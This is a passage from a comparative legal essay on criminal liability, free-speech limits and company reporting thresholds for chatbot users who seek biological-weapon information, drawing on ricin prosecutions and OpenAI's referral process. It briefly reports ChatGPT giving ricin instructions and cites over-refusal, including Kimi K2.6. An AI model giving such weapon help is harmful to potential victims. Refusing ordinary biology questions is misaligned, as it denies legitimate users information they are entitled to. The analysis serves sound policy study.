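In the United States, the first three steps give the police good reason to worry but usually don't support a biological-weapons charge. Reading is lawful, and so is keeping what he read. The word "threatens" in section 175 probably doesn't cover a remark to a chatbot, because no person received the threat. He becomes liable when he tries to get the toxin. If he orders ordinary materials instead, a jury would have to decide whether the purchase was a substantial step toward the crime, and his earlier messages could be the deciding evidence.

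In England, a user who asks an AI how to make a biological weapon may be guilty of an offence as soon as he reads the answer. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 covers a "document or record", which probably includes an AI's answer on a screen, though Parliament had web pages and files in mind. A man who wants to kill his brother for an inheritance could commit this terrorism offence without being a terrorist, since planning a murder is hardly a reasonable excuse for having the instructions. If the user does intend terrorism, asking the question may already count as preparation under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, and what he writes afterwards helps to prove that offence.

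In Germany, the inheritance-hunter commits no offence by telling the chatbot his plan or by reading or saving its answer, but a man with a terrorist purpose commits one as soon as he has properly studied the answer, and may do so even if he never saves it. In BGH (2020), the Federal Court of Justice upheld the reasoning behind the conviction of a man who had watched a bomb-making video online and drawn a detailed sketch from it, although the trial court had not found that he saved the video. The court held that studying the contents was enough, but that a fleeting look would not be. A chatbot user who asks ten follow-up questions would find it hard to argue that he had only glanced at the answer.

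German law sometimes punishes a bare statement of intent. Under section 30 of the criminal code, it is an offence to seriously declare to someone else that you are ready to commit a grave crime such as murder. In *4 Jahre 9 Monate Freiheitsstrafe wegen Anschlagsplanungen* (Landgericht Düsseldorf, 2022), a regional court announced a sentence of four years and nine months for a man whose main offence was declaring himself ready to commit murder and other crimes. The rule exists largely because a promise to another person can create pressure to keep it. A chatbot can't hold anyone to a promise, so the same words typed to ChatGPT would probably not be an offence.

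The three countries' laws largely agree once the man tries to order the toxin, because all three belong to the Biological Weapons Convention and have made private possession of such weapons a crime. They differ mainly on earlier steps that leave no trace outside the computer.

### Le and the Cologne case

*United States v. Le* shows how strong a case prosecutors can build from an attempted purchase. In December 2014 Cheng Le, who lived in New York, asked a seller on a hidden online marketplace whether he sold ricin. The seller was an undercover FBI employee, and the two exchanged more than two dozen encrypted messages over the next three weeks. Le presented himself as a broker for buyers who wanted people dead, wrote that "it is death itself we're selling here", and asked how a killing might escape suspicion.

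Le then ordered the toxin, paid $300 in Bitcoin and gave another man's name for the delivery. The FBI sent him a harmless substitute. Agents watched him collect the parcel in latex gloves, followed him home and arrested him. They found the package open and his laptop logged into the accounts that had placed the order. Le told the jury that he had not known about any ricin and that an associate had used the laptop. The jury convicted him of attempting to acquire a toxin for use as a weapon, among other crimes, and he received 16 years. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *New York Man Sentenced to 16 Years in Prison*, described the trial conviction as the first of its kind in that federal district.

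Under almost every test for attempt, Le would have been guilty of attempting to acquire ricin. He had finished his part of the purchase, and the parcel was in his flat. A charge of attempted murder would have been much weaker, because he had no working poison and, as far as the court reported, nobody had given him a victim's name.

On appeal, Le argued that Congress had not meant a weapons law to cover a plan for an ordinary local murder. He relied on *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply the chemical-weapons law to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them. The appeals court upheld Le's convictions, reasoning that his crime was not purely local because he had used the internet and the postal service to get a deadly toxin. Le had not raised the argument at trial, so the court reviewed it only for plain error,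 which makes the ruling a somewhat weaker precedent. Still, the ruling suggests that federal law would cover someone who ordered a toxin online to kill his own relatives.

The defendant in a similar British case was less obviously planning to kill anyone. In 2015, Mohammed Ali, a computer programmer from Liverpool, tried to buy ricin on the dark web from another undercover FBI agent, who arranged for him to receive harmless powder. Ali said he was curious and did not want to hurt anyone. Prosecutors did not need to prove that he planned to kill. The jury convicted him of attempting to possess a chemical weapon, and the judge sentenced him to eight years. Curiosity might have excused him if he had only asked about ricin, but he had paid for a supply of it.

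The Cologne ricin case went further than either attempted purchase, because the suspect made the toxin. CTC at West Point, a terrorism research centre at the US military academy, published an account of the case in August 2018, two months after the arrest of Sief Allah H., a Tunisian living in Cologne. The authorities had already received several warnings about him. City officials were suspicious when he reported a lost passport, and a member of the public said he was probably a supporter of the Islamic State group. But round-the-clock surveillance began only after a British intelligence agency noticed his online purchases of materials and equipment. When police raided his building, they found 84.3 milligrams of ricin and parts for a bomb.

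At first, prosecutors could not show what he meant to do with the poison. According to the Belgian broadcaster BRF, they saw no sign of a concrete attack plan, and the arrest warrant relied on the law against making biological weapons. That law let them keep him in custody while investigators searched his phones. According to CTC, the phones contained about 33,000 text and chat messages and bomb-making manuals. Prosecutors alleged that a contact on the messaging app Telegram had advised him about ricin.

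By early 2019 the charges had grown, and prosecutors accused him and his wife of jointly making a biological weapon and preparing a serious act of violence against the state under the old section 89a, according to the higher regional court that handled the case (OLG Düsseldorf, 2019). The central allegation was that they had spent months preparing an attack with a bomb and ricin. He denied it. The National's *German court convicts ISIS-inspired terrorist of biological bomb plot* reports that he claimed to be practising his skills for when he joined the Islamic State group. The court rejected this defence and sentenced him to ten years in March 2020, according to DW's *10 years for IS ricin attack plan* (2020).

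### What online activity proved

In the Le and Cologne cases, the suspect's attempt to get the material alerted investigators or prompted them to act, and his messages then helped show why he wanted it. Le's messages were also part of the purchase. In Cologne, instructions on a phone would have been weak evidence without the ricin, and even with the ricin, the attack was open to dispute until investigators read the messages.

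This pattern supports setting the referral threshold at the first concrete step outside the conversation, such as trying to obtain material. According to CTC's account, police prevented an attack in Cologne only because intelligence services had flagged the purchases. But cases that reach court are a biased sample. Police find buyers because they pose as sellers and monitor sales, and nobody was sending them chatbot conversations in 2014 or 2018. Earlier access to a suspect's questions might have helped, or police might have missed the important one among thousands from students and novelists.

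The BGH's 2020 case shows that messages can matter even when the suspect lacks the material. The man who studied the bomb-making video had some parts in his cellar, but not the basic substances for the explosive. Because what he had could not have made a working bomb, he was not guilty under the part of section 89a that covers essential items. But his messages supported the case against him under section 91. He had threatened in a Telegram group to kill intelligence officers, and three days later he asked the group for technical help with a bomb. The trial court gave him a one-year suspended sentence. The BGH sent the case back so that another panel could consider whether collecting the parts also counted as financing terrorism.

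Two recent German prosecutions rely on similar evidence, though neither set of charges proves guilt. In July 2025, Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Düsseldorf (2025), a regional prosecutor's office, announced charges against a man who had allegedly saved instructions for ricin and explosives on his phone and sent them to his other accounts. Prosecutors also accused him of sending money to support the Islamic State group, so the saved files were only part of the case. Four months later, prosecutors in Saxony charged a 17-year-old, according to *Verdacht des Verstoßes gegen das Kriegswaffenkontrollgesetz* (Staatsanwaltschaft Dresden, 2025). The charges included making and possessing a biological weapon and 13 counts of handling explosives without permission, and they depended more on what he had allegedly made than on what he had read.

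### Whether early liability punishes curiosity

Opponents of these laws object that the earlier the stage of preparation an offence covers, the more it punishes people for curiosity or for having the wrong thoughts. Puschke (2018), in *Das neue Terrorismusstrafrecht im Lichte der Verfassung*, raises this objection to an earlier German rule against leaving the country to train for an attack. Leaving is an attempt to prepare for training, and the training is itself only preparation for an attack. He considers the rule probably the legislature's worst mistake in this field.

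The BGH took this worry seriously in 2014. The defendant had downloaded about 10,000 pages of extremist material, rented a room and collected everything he needed for a pipe bomb. Some of the explosive went off while he was mixing it. The court upheld section 89a but admitted that the law reached the limit of what the constitution allows, because it can punish actions that are harmless in themselves. To keep the law within that limit, the court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant was already firmly resolved to commit the attack. The trial court had found only that he accepted the possibility of using the bomb in public, so the BGH set the verdict aside and sent the case back.

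A man with a nearly finished bomb won that appeal, so a requirement of firm intent offers real protection to someone who has only asked a chatbot some questions. The court answered the complaint about punishing thoughts by explaining that the offence requires both a violent purpose and one of the listed acts. The 2026 version of section 89a states the required intention for most of those acts.

This reply doesn't work for section 58 in Britain, because prosecutors don't have to prove a violent purpose. The reasonable-excuse defence protects defendants instead. Once the defendant produces some evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent to the case. A virologist, a reporter or a historian of the Cold War should therefore be safe from conviction.

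A bored teenager can be less sure of having a reasonable excuse. The Act lists research and journalism but not curiosity, and a jury generally decides whether an excuse is reasonable. In *R v G*, the defendant was a prisoner with a mental illness who said he had collected the material to annoy the prison staff. The House of Lords held that this could not be a reasonable excuse, although it was evidence that he had no terrorist plan. By the time a court hears the teenager's defence, the police may have searched his home, taken his computer and told his school.

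Chatbots make the problem worse because users don't control the answers. Someone can guess what a bomb manual contains from its title, but someone who asks a chatbot why ricin is so dangerous may get a general explanation or practical details he never asked for. Under section 58, whether he risks committing an offence could depend on which answer he gets. The protection for people who had no reason to expect such information would help him the first time, but perhaps not if he kept the conversation and went back to it. This gives British users a reason to favour narrow blocking even if they distrust the police, since a refusal contains no information that is illegal to possess.

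The best argument for section 58 is that prosecutors often can't prove what a suspect intended until it is too late, while a person with a good reason for having detailed weapons instructions can usually explain it. The argument is strongest for step-by-step instructions and weak for general science, which the House of Lords tried to exclude. Germany's section 91 covers less conduct because it requires a terrorist purpose, so the prisoner in *R v G* would not have been guilty under it if his story was true. Requiring a terrorist purpose would also be fairer to chatbot users, most of whom leave no evidence of any purpose.

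### What this means for a referral threshold

A legislature could define the referral threshold as evidence of a crime, but this would work badly for biological questions. In Britain, the threshold would be too low. If ChatGPT gave a practical answer to a question about a toxin, OpenAI would have some evidence that the user had committed a section 58 offence, and it usually couldn't tell whether he had a reasonable excuse. It would have to refer every such user, including students and novelists, or ask them all why they wanted the information.

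In the United States and Germany, the same threshold could be too high. The ricin user who wrote about killing their parents had probably not broken section 175 unless they had also done something outside the conversation. German law would not have treated the planned killing as a terrorist offence, because it was a family matter. A company that reported only crimes might therefore have reported a British doctoral student but not this user.

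Companies would also have to know where each user was and which law applied there. OpenAI could apply the strictest law everywhere, but it would then be using Britain's rule on reading to report Americans for questions that are lawful in the United States. It could instead write separate rules for each country, but it would have to rely on internet addresses, which many users disguise.

Mitsch (2025) argues in *Strafbare Verbrechensvorbereitung mit Messer und Pkw* that criminal law should be a last resort, and that stopping people from preparing serious crimes is mainly a job for police law, which lets officers act to prevent danger before a crime is complete. If police powers are too weak, he thinks the legislature should change them rather than the criminal code. Under the same approach to chatbots, a company could refer the ricin user to the police because the parents might be in danger,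 and officers could check on the parents without first deciding whether the user had committed an offence.

All three countries could use the same threshold if it were based on danger, such as a stated intention to kill or a dangerous request followed by a first concrete act. A question alone would not meet it, even where reading the answer might be illegal. Germany already makes a somewhat similar distinction in its general duty to report planned crimes. According to the Bundesgesetzblatt, the offences that can trigger this duty after the 2026 reform include preparation under section 89a, but the reform did not add the section 91 offence of obtaining instructions.

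Such a threshold would miss some people whom British prosecutors could convict, including a terrorist who gathers information but is careful not to reveal why. To catch him from the conversation alone, a company would have to infer his purpose from his questions, and it would also end up reporting many innocent people who had asked the same ones.

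## Whether the law can forbid instructions

Britain can punish a user for reading weapons instructions. A government that wants to stop a chatbot from writing them must consider free speech protections, which are strongest in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. It doesn't bind private companies, so OpenAI may refuse any question. It is much less clear whether Congress could order OpenAI to refuse, or whether a court could hold the company liable for answering.

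### A company's own refusals

A virologist whose question Claude refuses to answer has no constitutional claim against Anthropic, even if the question was harmless. The First Amendment may even protect the refusal. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' decisions about which posts to carry as editorial choices, like a newspaper's. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the same protection covers an AI company's choices about training data and guardrails. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), a federal court in San Jose took a similar view of platforms' decisions to block speech, but not of their recommendations. If judges extend this reasoning to chatbots, a state could not easily force a company to answer questions about viruses. Scientists whose harmless questions are refused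 would have to persuade the companies to answer them.

The First Amendment bars officials from privately coercing a company into suppressing speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a gun-rights group to sue a New York regulator who had allegedly threatened insurers to make them drop it as a customer. A senator may therefore urge OpenAI to make its chatbot refuse more questions, but a regulator may not threaten the company with unrelated penalties to force it to do so.

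### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

If a chatbot's answers are not speech, the First Amendment hardly limits what Congress can forbid. The best-known ruling on this came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother who blamed her 14-year-old son's suicide on his conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to Middle Tennessee State University, which has a First Amendment centre. But Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output.

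That ruling decided whether the case could go forward, before either side had presented its evidence. The case then settled without a definitive answer, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* by Lyons (2026), who thinks many outputs deserve protection. A Georgia state court had suggested that such outputs could be expressive, according to *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, a comparison of the two rulings by the law firm Davis+Gilbert.

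Sceptics point out that a model has no opinions to express and that nobody at the company chose the words. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly questioned whether a platform that hands its decisions to an AI tool is still making its own expressive choice. Barthold replies that people make those choices earlier, when they train the model. But that argument is weaker for an answer the company tried to prevent. OpenAI, for example, could hardly call a recipe for ricin its editorial message when it trained ChatGPT to withhold one.

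The user's right to receive information is a better ground for protection because it doesn't depend on who wrote the words. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The law violated the American readers' First Amendment rights, even if the foreign senders had none. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free-speech group FIRE, warns that without protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. At a September panel transcribed by NetCaucus (2026), Megan Iorio of the privacy organisation EPIC shared the worry about officials controlling what people learn, but rejected both extreme answers, arguing that only some of what developers do is expressive.

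Whether chatbot output counts as speech matters most for ordinary science. Congress could forbid chatbots to explain how vaccines work unless the explanation is speech that people have a right to receive. That right doesn't cover material the government could ban in a book, so for step-by-step help with a weapon, judges would turn to the older cases about people and publishers.

### Advocacy and instructions

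The Supreme Court's main rule on dangerous speech, from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), is that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if he is trying to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. If that rule covered instructions, it would protect nearly all help with biological weapons, because an attack would usually be weeks or months away.

Instructions don't advocate anything, though. The imminence rule rests on the idea that, given time, other speakers can talk an audience out of violence, but argument can't stop instructions from working. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), adds that instructions appeal to people who plan ahead, so publishing them months before a bombing is as dangerous as publishing them the day before.

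Lower courts have disagreed. Volokh found two federal appeals rulings that applied *Brandenburg* to help with tax evasion and gang activity, and several others that gave no protection to people who had intentionally helped with drug-making or contract killing. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a law against encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only people who purposely solicit or assist a particular unlawful act, and it treated such speech as unprotected. The Court did not decide whether the law can punish a publisher who doesn't want anyone to commit a crime.

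The closest case on instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), decided by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Paladin Press had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and James Perry followed it when he murdered three people. The victims' relatives sued Paladin, which conceded for the purposes of the case that it had meant the book to help criminals. The court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, because a person who deliberately helps a murderer does not gain immunity by giving that help in words. It found the manual so detailed that it was "as if the instructor were literally present with the would-be murderer".

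That description suits a chatbot better than a book, because a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions. But Paladin's concession about its purpose makes the case a poor precedent against OpenAI, which trains its models to refuse. The court also warned that the First Amendment might rule out liability for a publisher who merely knew, or could have foreseen, that some reader would misuse the information.

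No jury heard the case. According to IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, the publisher's insurer decided that a trial was too risky, and Paladin withdrew the book. Volokh notes that several people then posted free copies online, which made the book easier to get. The maker of a hosted chatbot has more control, since it can correct an answer for every user at once.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) concerned the danger of the information more than the publisher's purpose. The government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge issued the order, although American courts almost never block a publication in advance. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the order. Volokh doubts that the article endangered anyone, because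 any country with the industry to build such a bomb probably had scientists who could work out the design. That argument applies poorly to biological weapons, which need much less industry. One trial judge's order is weak precedent, but Volokh takes it as a sign of what judges will do when the government warns of mass death.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned teaching that was restricted because of who would receive it. An American group wanted to train two foreign organisations, both on the US list of terrorist groups, in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on that training, partly because peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence. The ban applies only to people who know what kind of group they are helping, and it leaves them free to speak independently of the group. If Congress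 can forbid teaching such groups international law, it can surely forbid teaching them to make ricin. But the ruling is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its operator seldom knows whom a user works for.

### Speech with lawful and criminal uses

Volokh's article addresses the problem these cases leave open. A chemistry textbook, a realistic thriller and a report on a software flaw can all help a criminal, and the author can't tell which readers are criminals. The same details help everyone else see which security gaps to close and which laws need changing. He cites a 2001 paper on a vaccine-resistant mouse virus. The paper advanced science and alerted governments to a threat, but it also made that threat somewhat worse.

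He would let the government restrict speech that substantially helps someone commit a crime in any of three situations:

- The speaker addresses a few people and knows that they are likely to use the information for a crime.
- The information has almost no lawful use, as with a stolen password.
- The information could contribute to an extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack that kills tens of thousands of people.

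Volokh is confident about speech to known criminals and tentative about the other two. He sets a high bar for harm because he expects that, with a lower one, courts would gradually allow bans on less harmful speech. A court that had upheld a ban on bomb-making instructions would find it hard to reject one on drug-making instructions, then one on help with breaking into banks, and eventually one on descriptions of how people evade taxes. He therefore accepts that free speech may lead to a few deaths beyond the 17,000 or so homicides that the United States had each year when he wrote.

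Most of the users in the Wall Street Journal's report asked about poisons. A recipe that could kill two parents doesn't threaten tens of thousands of people, and toxicologists have lawful uses for much of the same information. Under Volokh's test, the government could therefore forbid the answer only if the chatbot's maker knew what the user was planning.

Volokh would also not ask judges to estimate how likely an attack is, because nobody can do it reliably. The same uncertainty affects the expected-loss calculation for blocking. Leaving out the probability makes the rule workable, but a court could then uphold a ban on information that adds almost no risk. His requirement that the speech give substantial help only partly solves this problem, because help can be substantial even if nobody is likely to want it.

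### A narrow ban and a broad one

Suppose Congress is choosing between two laws:

- **Narrow ban.** A company that offers an AI model to the public must take reasonable measures to stop it from giving step-by-step help to make or spread a biological agent or toxin that could kill 10,000 people in one attack. The ban exempts verified researchers and all general explanations.
- **Broad ban.** No company may let an AI model give anyone information that could help a person make or use a poison, toxin or pathogen.

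Both laws single out speech by its content. Unless a court recognised an exception like Volokh's, it would normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing mass killing is plainly a compelling interest, so the argument would be about whether the laws are narrowly tailored.

Volokh shows that the Supreme Court has used that phrase in two senses. In the stricter sense, a law may not block much lawful speech to stop harmful speech. The Court struck down a ban on selling adults any book unfit for children because it would "burn the house to roast the pig". In the looser sense, a law may block some lawful speech if nothing narrower would work. The Court relied on this sense in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992) when it upheld a ban on all campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, although most campaigners don't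 intimidate anyone.

The narrow ban has a fair chance even in the demanding sense. It covers requests like those in BioTIER's most dangerous group of questions, and it exempts verified specialists. The Court has also become more tolerant of identity checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that makes adults prove their age to visit pornographic websites, applying a weaker test than strict scrutiny.

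A company challenging the law would first argue that the evidence of danger is too weak. It could cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court rejected California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the state's studies showed only a correlation with aggression. It could also cite the laboratory trial, which found no significant uplift. The government would point to the computer-task study, the newer models and *Holder*, in which the Court did not demand conclusive proof of a danger to national security. That would probably be enough, but a large trial of current models that found no uplift would make the government's case much weaker.

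The challenger could then propose controls on materials as a less restrictive alternative. Federal rules on DNA orders still leave out much of the private market, so a judge might reasonably ask why Congress restricted speech before fully regulating sales. The government would have to show that screening alone would protect the public less well, and it could point to gaps in screening, such as split orders and old benchtop DNA synthesizers.

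Banning chatbots from giving instructions achieves less if the same instructions are in libraries and on websites. Volokh thinks courts may strike down a restriction on information that stays easy to find elsewhere, because it burdens speech and prevents little crime. The government's case depends on the difference between scattered facts and a usable plan. The government could also cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a legislature need not deal with every part of a problem at once.

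Drafting the narrow ban would be difficult too. Companies need to know in advance what the law covers, but an attacker could learn from a precise public list of forbidden details which ones matter. Congress could describe the topics in general terms and have a regulator give companies the specifics in confidence, though courts dislike speech rules that the public can't read. The phrase "reasonable measures" helps somewhat, because a company with sound filters would not break the law whenever a clever user got past them.

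The broad ban would almost certainly fail in either sense. It would cover toxicologists, crime novelists, the CDC's outbreak team, and even a parent who asks which garden plants are poisonous to keep a toddler away from them, because the same answer could help a poisoner. It would also push companies towards over-refusal on the scale of Kimi K2.6. Even a judge who used the forgiving sense would notice that Congress could have passed the narrow ban. The Court has repeatedly refused to let the state restrict what all adults may read because a few could misuse it, so the government would have trouble defending the ban by arguing that only a broad law stops small-scale poisonings.

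A lawsuit over another kind of AI output may show how courts treat broadly worded laws. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in pictures. In *strict scrutiny*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Gellis have no sympathy for such tools but consider the law far too broad to be constitutional.

### Liability for an answer

Congress has already made some teaching about weapons a crime. Within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban, but Congress first asked for a legal study. The Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) concluded that the government could not ban such information indiscriminately, but could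 punish a person who shared it meaning to assist a crime or knowing that a particular recipient was planning one. Congress passed a law with similar limits in 1999.

The law is section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, which the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets out in full. It covers explosives and weapons of mass destruction, including weapons that use a biological agent or toxin. A person may not teach anyone to make or use such a weapon, or distribute information about doing so, in either of two situations:

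- The teacher intends the information to help with a federal crime of violence.
- The teacher knows that the recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, and an organisation can be fined up to $500,000. A professor who lectures on anthrax commits no offence, even if a student is secretly planning an attack.

Neither form of the offence fits a chatbot well. The word "person" in the statute includes companies but almost certainly not software, so a prosecutor would have to prove what OpenAI, rather than ChatGPT, intended or knew. The company doesn't intend its users to commit murder. A company usually knows things through its employees, and no employee reads an ordinary answer before the user does. OpenAI must realise that a few of its 1.2 billion weekly users mean harm, but the statute requires knowledge about the person who receives the information.

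The ricin case shows how much a prosecution could depend on timing. According to Digi.no, ChatGPT gave the instructions before the user had revealed any plan. If the threat had come first, OpenAI would have stored it, but perhaps no one would have read it. A court could treat a stored message as the company's knowledge, though that would stretch the usual meaning of the word. The prosecution would have a much stronger case if a reviewer had read the threat and left the account open, and ChatGPT had then given more help.

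Even then, the planned crime would have to be federal. Congress dropped a clause that would have covered some state crimes, and ordinary murder is usually a state crime. However, the ruling against Cheng Le suggests that federal weapons law can apply to some private poisonings.

Like a reporting duty, a law that depends on knowledge gives companies a reason not to read their users' messages. The doctrine of wilful blindness weakens that reason, because courts treat a defendant as knowing a fact if he strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. But a company that has simply never hired enough reviewers is probably not wilfully blind.

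Congress could lower the requirement to recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A company might meet that standard if it released a model without safeguards after its own tests showed that the model gave step-by-step help. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court accepted recklessness as enough to punish threats. But answers about biology, unlike threats, have many lawful uses, and the *Rice* court doubted that even knowledge would always be enough to punish instructions. The narrow ban avoids much of this difficulty because it requires precautions and doesn't depend on what anyone knew about a particular user.

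Lawsuits are the other route to liability. The First Amendment applies to them too, because a court that awards damages for speech is using the state's power. MTSU's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* bases this point on the Supreme Court's 1964 ruling in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that courts can still punish a chatbot's output when its content falls outside the First Amendment, as some false statements do.

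Several lawsuits are testing whether the law can forbid instructions. A widow whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and she has told a federal court that free speech does not shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects that case to give other plaintiffs a model to follow and legislators a list of things to ban. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would apply product-liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue the developers (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*).

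Volokh sees no reason to treat damages more leniently than criminal penalties. A speaker who has to pay for every harm but collects little of the benefit will say too little. This is less true of OpenAI than of an unpaid blogger, because OpenAI charges many of its users. Still, OpenAI doesn't earn the full value of a vaccine that ChatGPT helped someone design, so the threat of large verdicts could lead it to refuse more biology questions than the public would want.

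### Europe and Canada

European and Canadian courts would probably find both bans easier to uphold, because their constitutional texts expressly allow governments to limit expression. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas", so a European user doesn't have to derive a right to receive answers from a right to speak. It also lets governments restrict that freedom for reasons such as public safety and the prevention of crime. Any restriction must have a clear basis in law, meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim.

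The narrow ban should pass that test easily. Britain's section 58 already goes further, since it punishes the reader. In *Jobe v. United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a challenge to it without a full hearing. The broad ban would be more likely to fail. Unlike section 58, it would allow no excuses, so a toxicologist would have a strong argument that it was disproportionate.

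In Canada, section 2(b) of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression, and courts read it to cover almost anything that conveys meaning except violence and threats of violence. Section 1 allows reasonable limits that the government can justify in a free and democratic society. Under *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the government must show that a law has an important aim, serves that aim, impairs the right as little as reasonably possible, and has benefits that outweigh its harm. These tests would apply to Bill C-34 if regulators used it to make chatbots withhold information about biology.

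Canadian judges might also narrow an overbroad law instead of striking it down. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the offence of possessing child pornography but added two exceptions for private material that posed little risk to children. It could likewise add an exception for research and medicine to the broad ban. American courts are less willing to rewrite a statute, so Congress would be wise to write the exceptions itself.

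The countries also differ in how much proof they require. When the science is uncertain, Canadian courts accept a "reasoned apprehension of harm", and the experts' transcripts and the computer-task study would probably meet that standard. An American court applying *Brown* would examine much more closely whether chatbots had made an attack more likely. The inconclusive laboratory trial could therefore be a serious obstacle to a ban in the United States but only a minor one in Canada.

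## Whether companies can recognise a dangerous user

A reporting duty only works if an AI company can tell the few users who are planning an attack from the many who ask similar questions for other reasons. Companies are most likely to manage this when a user writes that they are going to kill people. The evidence suggests that companies usually can't tell from questions about biology alone, and Anthropic has admitted that it couldn't tell with some of its own users.

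### How OpenAI decides whom to refer

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post from April, describes a process with four stages:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and programs that recognise copies of known files.
2. Trained staff read what the software has flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, act against the account or pass the case on.
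3. Investigators look more closely at the few cases that suggest serious real-world harm, and rate the risk against structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

A user can meet the criteria without naming all three of a target, a method and a time. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Unlike a ban, which the user can appeal against, a visit from the police can't be undone.

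OpenAI's process looks much as it did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In 2025, Gizmodo described a system that flagged conversations about harming others for a human reviewer, who could report an imminent threat to the police. After the shooting, OpenAI promised Canada's AI minister that it would periodically reassess the thresholds its detection software uses. But the test for calling the police still includes the words "imminent" and "credible", as it did when OpenAI decided not to report the shooter. If the company now refers more people, either its software flags more of them or its staff interpret those words more broadly. Outsiders can't tell which, because the post doesn't include the structured criteria. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised OpenAI for sharing little detail about how the system works.

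OpenAI wrote the post with shootings, bombings and threats against officials in mind, and mentions weapons development only in a list of forbidden uses. It monitors conversations about biology separately, and the post doesn't explain how a worrying case from that monitoring would reach the people who decide on referrals.

### What OpenAI's figures leave out

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is roughly one for every six million weekly users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats against specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI also gave no figure for biology, so the number of referrals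 about biological weapons could be zero.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. Rijo relates that one concerned a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how he would murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only his side of the conversation. The chatbot's replies could matter a great deal, because they might show that he was using ChatGPT to write a story, or that it had encouraged him.

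Those dates put the arrest in June, before the quarter the figure covers. The other story was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The Brazilian case shows that OpenAI can notice a plan that develops over weeks, but two examples the company picked can't show how the other referrals turned out.

OpenAI's regular transparency figures don't help much either. *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 75 content requests and 10 emergency requests, and disclosed data for only one of the emergency requests. These totals leave out referrals that the company starts itself, even though it made more of those in three months than it received content requests in the six months before.

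OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will contain anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans, so the first report could contain little more than the October announcement.

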